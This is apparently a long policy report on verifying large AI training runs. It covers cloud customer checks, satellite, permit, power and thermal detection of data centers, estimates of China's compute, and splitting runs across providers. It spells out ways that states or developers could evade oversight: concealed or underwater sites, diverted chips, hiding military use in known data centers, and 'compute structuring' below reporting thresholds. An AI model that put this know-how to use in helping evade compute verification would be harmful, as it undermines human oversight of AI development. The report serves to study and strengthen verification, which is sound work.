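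The strength of the reply depends on the threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million at $2 an hour, so providers would have more customers to check each year as chips get cheaper. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would avoid those extra checks but, according to Kaplan, would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

Customers may also leave for countries with fewer rules. This was part of why Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services. They argued that China would then put all its effort into its own computing capacity, and the US would know less about what Chinese companies were doing. Heim and colleagues favor common international standards, and raise the possibility of selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt them. They admit that this could hurt the American chip industry, and it would work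 only as long as the United States and its allies made the best chips.

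## What satellites, power records and permits reveal

Chips that a company keeps for itself leave no cloud records, but they still need a building, a large power supply and cooling equipment. An outsider can look for these without the owner's permission. The most detailed public effort is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. IT power is what a site can supply to its servers, storage and network, excluding cooling and lighting.

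### How analysts find a data center

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organization's analysts get most of their leads on data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the sites in satellite images. For example, The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land in images of Madison County, and recognized the buildings on it because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

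From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse, but the equipment around it distinguishes it. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along a wall. The site normally also has a substation, which in the United States is an open gray lot full of metal frames and cables, but in China is often inside its own building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

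Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are ten meters across, are detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images with pixels 30 centimeters across or smaller, which they usually have to buy.

Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators are a rough guide to its size. But Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers. Plans also change after filing, and many local governments put nothing online.

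### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to keep up with its computing load. Epoch estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

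Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. A third formula turns power into chips:

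Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. An H100's share of its server's power is 1.275 kilowatts, which already includes the server overhead. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 1.45 kilowatts per H100, so a building with 79 megawatts of IT power could hold roughly 54,000 H100s. Epoch converts other chips to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic and dividing by the H100's speed.

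Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* reports that land clearing began in November 2021. It dates the opening of the first building to April 2024, because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. Google uses its own chips there, called TPUs. Epoch generally infers the chip generation from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. The table shows what each building adds.

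| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Compute added, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first on the same power, but a satellite image would show little or nothing of the difference. An analyst would probably also miss it if Google replaced the old chips in the first building with new ones. The three buildings now in operation have about 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilization.

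### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch could check its cooling model at Omaha, where one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Both figures are well over twice the 79 megawatts of IT power that Epoch lists for each building, and cooling overhead alone could hardly explain the gap. Operators may install spare towers, for example. An analyst who estimates cooling capacity accurately may therefore still not know how much power the servers draw.

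In a second case where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimate was again nearly exact. In other cases, Epoch compared the model's results with reference values such as the power implied by a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values. This is a good result, but Epoch had tuned the model using the same reference data, so its estimates for a new site could well be worse. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Epoch's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

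The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch therefore prefers to combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

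Where permits are not available, analysts rely more on small visual clues and on what the owner says. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of buildings at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from parked cars and from the colored smears that moving fan blades leave on satellite images. Water vapor above the towers suggested that one building was still running nine months after it opened. Epoch estimates the site's IT power at 170 megawatts and its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. However, its projection for a building due to open in 2028 multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by a reported rack occupancy of 76%. A government that distrusted Huawei or the local authorities could not use such figures as independent evidence.

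### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 44% of the global total across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch has to estimate the global total from chip sales.

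The 46% covers only what public research has found, and intelligence agencies can probably see much more. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and relies on commercial images and publicly available documents. Much of the missing 54% may be in ordinary data centers that Epoch has not yet covered but the local utility knows about. Intelligence agencies can also use their own satellites, intercept communications and recruit informants, though how much they find that way is secret.

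The 46% is also not the chance of catching a cheat, because most owners of the sites in the database made no effort to hide them, and many announced them to the press. Coverage is thinnest where a rival government would most want it. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in its version are in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

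### Ajman and Memphis

Images are most useful for checking a specific claim about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists tried this on a data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site, and an image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also made the original opening date, the third quarter of 2025, look impossible. By April, the company itself had given December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

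The other case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October shows 12, within the 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then. The photographs that exposed the violation came from an airplane flown over the site for that purpose. The Federation argues that a satellite could have done the same job, which seems likely for turbines standing in the open. Airplanes also need access to the airspace, which a state with something to hide can refuse.

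The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one large substation at the same site. A third substation in the images was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts. The utility's announcement of the expansion gave the same figure. Epoch's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts.

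These cases bear on a disagreement about how useful satellite images are. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation replies that images can verify visible equipment and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results on power since then are better than Heim and Pilz's doubts would suggest, but the Omaha buildings show that their doubts about chips still hold. The Ajman and Memphis cases provide no evidence about chips, and in both, the analysts knew from the start where to look.

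### How small a site can be and still stand out

Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller, mainly because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten worked through three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large chiller plant | few of comparable size |
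| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small condensers beside a 12-meter container | any shop or office with packaged air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but that smaller sites are much less likely to be detected.

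The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single source, a classifier for satellite images that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the classifier was never tested on a site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range, or lower with a better classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows what is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find.

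Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand would give analysts a thousand false alarms to investigate for every million ordinary buildings it checked. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well AI models recognize ten kinds of infrastructure in satellite data. In the version of the test with separate results for each kind, the best model had an F1 score of 0.51 for data centers. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real sites found, so a model that scored 50% on both would have an F1 of 0.5. These were general-purpose models with only a simple classifier trained on top, so a purpose-built system might do considerably better. For now, the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images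 alone without knowing roughly where they are.

The detection limit is also measured in power, while the rules are about compute. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about right for H100s. With the chips that Epoch assumes for the third Omaha building, 10 megawatts would support about 14,000 H100-equivalents, and with those it projects for the fifth, about 51,000. At 40% utilization, 51,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. If the projection is right, by 2028 a site at the edge of what Clymer's classifier could recognize will be able to train a model that today requires a much larger, more visible site. A developer could also spread training across several small sites.

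### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All of this assumes the owner is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that this range is very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied concealment. Counting chips from production records gives only a loose upper limit, on the order of a million chips.

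An extreme way to hide a data center would be to put it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. The best chance of detecting it would be during construction, since few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. After that, maintenance work might still reveal it, but its heat would be hard to detect except in very shallow or calm water. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its owner could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

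A data center on land is also easiest to detect during construction, when workers clear the ground, pour foundations and install equipment in the open. Once finished, it changes little from one image to the next. Images from the construction period can even show the planned layout of the server rows. An analyst who becomes suspicious years later can check archived images, if a satellite photographed the place at the right time. At underground sites, seismic sensors could pick up vibration from cooling machinery. They have to be close by, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking at the suppliers of other specialized data center equipment, and expect images to work best when combined with visits to suspect sites.

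### Power records and heat

A data center uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could search its records for large, flat loads, but it would also find smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts, and the largest reach 500 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, a cold-storage warehouse or a large hotel looks similar to a data center. At 100 kilowatts, the search would find more customers than anyone could check.

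Power records have the advantage of being independent of satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts around the clock is worth inspecting. But ordinary billing records are too coarse to show the rhythm of training that Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method is meant to detect.

A data center's owner can avoid utility records by generating power on site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce roughly enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. A state with naval reactors could perhaps power a hidden site of that size without connecting it to the grid. Few companies could do this, but many are now building gas plants beside their data centers for commercial reasons, so private generation is less suspicious than it used to be. Power monitoring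 also depends on the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government is unlikely to get.

Heat is harder to hide because satellites can measure it without the operator's help. SatVu, which sells thermal images, reports that its image of a large American data center shows which chillers and transformers are active and which parts of the site are dormant. The company has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is modest. A newer SatVu satellite, launched in March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. This could help show whether a finished building is in use, which is hard to tell from ordinary images, but not what the building is for. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that thermal satellites have also recorded heat from a Bitcoin mine.

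### What the chips are doing, and for whom

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who uses the site. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the Memphis site with the turbines, and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. An analyst could not have learned this from the building. For Omaha, Epoch names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

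An image also would not show whether the chips are training a model or running one, and a site can switch between the two overnight. Training produces distinctive network traffic, but that traffic stays on the cables between the servers. The traffic that crosses the site's boundary is modest and irregular, and an operator could hide it by cutting the training network off from the internet. Capacity is also only an upper limit on use, since data centers on average draw about 60% to 80% of the power they could, according to Epoch AI.

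A regulator can still compare these estimates with what a company declares. If a company reports 50,000 chips and owns buildings with room for 200,000, it needs to explain the difference. But it can answer that half the space is empty and that a customer rents the rest. Thermal images might disprove the first claim, but the regulator would need the rental records to check the second.

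## Training in a developer's or a state's own facilities

When an operator runs its own chips in its own facility, no cloud provider keeps a second set of records on how the chips are used. How much an outsider can learn depends mainly on who the operator is and where the facility is. A company training in its own country has to obey that country's laws, but a government or military project there may be exempt. Foreign regulators have no authority over either in a country that does not cooperate.

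| Operator | Disclosure | Cloud records | Outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company at home, on its own chips | the law can require it, but the company supplies the figures | none for the company's own use | works, with help from permits and power records |
| Government or military project at home | usually no duty | only if it rents chips, and possibly secret | images work; the government can withhold permits and power records |
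| Any project in an uncooperative country | no legal reach; depends on goodwill | little legal reach, except over chips abroad | images work; most other records depend on the state |

### Companies that own their chips

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent out much of this compute, so not all of it escapes cloud reporting, but the part they keep can be very large. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly as its own TPUs. At 40% utilization, 1% of that capacity could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months without Google having to bill anyone.

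Disclosure laws and outside observation still work when a company trains in its own facilities. A regulator can fine the company, employees can report it, and outsiders can easily spot its largest sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's newer Memphis data center at 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, based on satellite and drone images and company statements. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Their use of it should leave contracts and invoices, but SpaceXAI's own use leaves only internal records.

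While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 partly closed this gap by requiring owners to report very large clusters whether or not they rented them out. A KYC rule could go further by treating the owner as its own customer and requiring it to report its own chip-hours above a threshold. The company would still supply the figures, though an auditor could compare them with its electricity bills.

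Without such a duty, estimates of a developer's compute depend on what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted that figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch was less certain about Anthropic's compute.

### Military and national-security projects

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor builds or runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers systems that also have civilian uses.

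This exclusion is for AI systems, whereas the 10^25 FLOP reporting duty applies to general-purpose models that go on the EU market. An army that trains a model for itself isn't selling it, so it may not have to report the model, though a lawyer could argue that it does because the exclusion doesn't cover models. A company that supplies the same model to businesses and to a defense ministry has to report it, but may not have to report a model it trains for the ministry alone.

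In the United States, Executive Order 14110 would have revealed little about the government's own projects. Companies and other organizations reported to the Department of Commerce, so a military laboratory would at most have informed another part of the same executive branch. The order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum. California's SB 53 can't cover these projects either, since a state generally has no power to regulate federal operations. The law also lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security. If a government project rents commercial chips, the cloud provider has records of it, but secrecy rules may prevent it from sharing them.

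Governments have reasons for secrecy other than cheating. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and data center builders, warned that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the likely opponents as state espionage organizations with 1,000 or more staff. Their hackers could attack from outside while other teams recruit insiders and tamper with hardware.

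A government that expects this will not want to publish where its chips are, who supplied them or how far a training run has progressed. It may also worry that a rival would speed up its own work if it learned of a large project. None of this is evidence that a secret project exists, and the calls for an American one have been public.

### How much compute China has

China is the most important foreign case because it has more AI compute than any country except the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from each source:

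| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access affects only the million or so abroad, which are also the least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data so far. This seems too optimistic from a regulator's point of view, because chips in a training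 run need fast connections to each other, and a cluster in Malaysia has those regardless of its distance from Beijing.

Other estimates are fairly close. In a companion article, a second ChinaTalk author worked from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The author said this method was less precise and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's share of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents would be roughly 2 million.

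Official Chinese figures allow another rough comparison. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia has 277 exaFLOP (277 × 10^18 FLOP) per second of AI compute, about 17% of the national total. The whole country would then have about 1,600 exaFLOP per second, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the authorities count in 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if they count in 8-bit.

These methods overlap, since ChinaTalk takes many of its chip numbers from Epoch. They mostly count chips that someone sold or declared, and their errors are large compared with a training run. The range for Chinese-made chips alone is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide. That is enough for 18 clusters of 30,000, each of which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. A national total can therefore show roughly how China compares with the United States, but it can't rule out a hidden project. Staff at the Federal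 Reserve (2026) treat data on China's AI clusters as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips matter for monitoring because they can be made, installed and used in China without crossing a border or passing through a foreign company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest producer, made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share is only 6%.

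Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data. Much of Huawei's production so far has used foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's software is also less mature, so counting its chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates their performance in practice.

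This is a serious handicap in a race with American companies, but much less of one for a government that wants to cross a fixed threshold in secret. If China diverted 5% of Huawei's 2026 output to a hidden project, the project would have 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 66 days at 40% utilization or 132 days at 20%. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the missing 5%, because they estimate Huawei's production partly from its memory supply and press reports, and their errors are larger than 5%.

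Chinese companies sometimes describe their own domestic clusters. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Outsiders have no measurements of the run, so Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible. A foreign regulator would also lack measurements to check a company that understated its compute.

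### Who owns and uses China's data centers

The Chinese state plans much of the country's data center construction in public. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes Eastern Data, Western Compute, a national program that Beijing launched in 2022 to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap, clean energy. The program has eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters, and provincial officials lead the construction groups in several hubs. State-owned telecom companies hold a third of national data center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry.

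Everlyn and colleagues count over 1,000 facilities with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, and note that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15. Most of this capacity is probably not for AI. China's AI chips, at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, would need about 4 gigawatts if they all used as much power per H100-equivalent as those at Huawei's Horinger site, though older chips would need more. An undeclared AI cluster could therefore occupy a building that foreign analysts have already listed as an ordinary data center.

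Cooling equipment can sometimes show whether a building houses powerful AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones of the site. The northern zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that its buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. They estimated that the other zones have about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Across that interval, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 21 to 80 days at 40% utilization.

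Analysts know less about the users. The largest tenant is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity by Everlyn and colleagues' estimate. It rents nearly all of that space, so its landlords know how much power it draws, but a foreign regulator can't order them to disclose it. ByteDance is also a private company and doesn't publish the financial reports that a listed company would. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and identifies ByteDance only as possibly the owner and user of the chips. VNET, the landlord, is listed in the United States and has said that the campus handles training.

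Some military links to China's AI buildout are documented. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 AI data centers, about half of them operational, and 856 organizations involved in the buildout. At least 88 of those organizations had ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or bodies under US sanctions. Strider is a private intelligence firm. "Ties" is a broad category and doesn't show what anyone trained at these sites. The list also includes only publicly announced sites, so it excludes secret ones.

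China advertises a good deal of its compute. The state newspaper *Global Times* covered the opening of a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts in *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Foreign reporters have also visited, and The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* cites reports by Agence France-Presse from Guizhou and by the South China Morning Post from Ulanqab. This openness helps analysts, but it depends on the state. Epoch AI used a local government notice that another building at Horinger had passed its completion checks to estimate when it will open, and the authorities could stop publishing such notices.

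### Could a state hide a large training run?

Researchers disagree about how visible a secret project would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) emphasizes that a data center involves many people, including AI researchers, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview. By contrast, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the activities that past agreements restricted, because only chips and data centers leave a notable physical trace and research needs relatively few chips.

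Both can be right, because they are partly about different activities. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a large building and people to maintain it. A small team testing better training methods may need neither, and its results could later make a large run unnecessary.

How much staff would reveal also depends on their government. The proposed agreement suggests that leaders call reporting hidden compute a patriotic duty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that they declare covert work a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. A government that runs the hidden project is unlikely to do either. The proposed agreement also says that sting operations, which can catch private groups buying chips illegally, would probably not work against a state.

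A state can withhold permits and power records, keep journalists away and refuse overflights. It can also afford much more extensive evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification.

But a state can't keep satellites from passing overhead, and it has limited control over foreign suppliers and over employees who leave the country. Reliance on Huawei's chips would also make a hidden Chinese site larger. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, a site like Horinger would need about 63 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's satellite classifier worked. The operator could use less power by training for longer. Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers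 in under a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so the operator could also build quickly and leave analysts less time to notice the construction.

A state may be able to hide a military project in a known data center instead of building a secret one. It could reserve 30,000 of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents for the project and tell the public that they were serving customers. The site would look the same from above, and analysts would probably not notice, since they are already unsure who uses China's largest data centers. To find out, they would need a source inside the building or a measuring device attached to the servers.

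## Training split across providers and small sites

A developer can divide a training run among several data centers, so that no single building or cloud provider handles all of it. Companies already do this, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. But the same techniques could let a developer keep each part of a run small enough that no one has to report it or is likely to notice it.

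### A few large clusters or many small machines

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates the work across several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors supply chips and nobody is in overall charge. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center, so both count as distributed, though neither company has published how far apart the data centers were.

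The distinction depends on who is in charge, which determines whom a law can bind. The size of the sites matters more for outside observation. If a company spread a run over hundreds of rooms, it would count as distributed training under this definition, but the rooms would be as hard to find as volunteers' machines.

Splitting a run between a few large clusters slows it only slightly. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the company WhiteFibre now offers customers a similar setup, with two data centers 83 kilometers apart linked as one cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a run on ten gigawatts of chips at several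 sites, which could reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

This kind of splitting does little to hide a run from satellites. If Epoch's ten gigawatts were split evenly across ten sites, each would be larger than Colossus 2 is today. But splitting can defeat a rule that applies to each site separately. Executive Order 14110 counted the capacity of a single data center, so a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centers would have had no reportable cluster. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access avoids this problem by counting linked data centers together.

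### Adding up the parts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and rents the chips equally from four cloud providers. Each provider supplies 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or the work of 10,000 H100s for 87 days at 40% utilization. If providers must report any customer who passes 10^26 FLOP, none of the four would report this one, even though the run exceeds the threshold by 20%. An alert set at half the threshold would not go off either.

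| Providers with equal shares | FLOP at each | Above 10^26? | Above 5 × 10^25? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 6 × 10^25 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3 × 10^25 | no | no | yes |
| 13 | 9.2 × 10^24 | no | no | no |

Splitting the run does not change the developer's duties. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 count the compute that went into the model, wherever the chips were, so an honest developer would still calculate 1.2 × 10^26. Splitting becomes a problem when a regulator wants to check that figure or when the developer has not declared the run. Kryś and colleagues call deliberate splitting "compute structuring".

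A lower reporting threshold for providers would help, as the last column shows, but they would have to report many more customers. Alternatively, someone could pool the providers' records and add up the parts of a training run, but the records would need to include several things that a single provider's bills do not.

The most basic requirement is a common way to identify the customer. The four accounts may belong to four companies, so every provider would have to record the ultimate owner, as under a KYC rule, and in the same format. The pool would also have to include customers far below the reporting line, because a pool limited to customers who had passed 10^26 FLOP would leave out the smaller rentals that need to be added up. Each customer's record would need the type and number of chips and the dates of use, so that an analyst could convert the rentals into FLOP and see which fall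 in the same period.

The pool has to go back far enough to cover a whole training run. A model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, therefore puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months at the current rate of progress, and at about two years under a treaty that slowed progress.

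Even a complete pool would not show whether the owner trained one model or four smaller ones. Network records could help tell these cases apart, because the parts of a single run must exchange data. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data each pool of chips sends and which internet addresses it communicates with. They expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, because each provider sees only its own end of the connection. They also found that work on KYC rules and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

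Competing cloud companies will not want to show each other their customer lists, so a regulator would probably have to hold the pooled records. The regulator would still lack records from uncooperative foreign providers and records of any part of the training run done on the developer's own chips.

### How separate groups of chips train one model

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model work in parallel on different pieces of text. After every step, the copies exchange their adjustments so that they stay identical, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 of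 them, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

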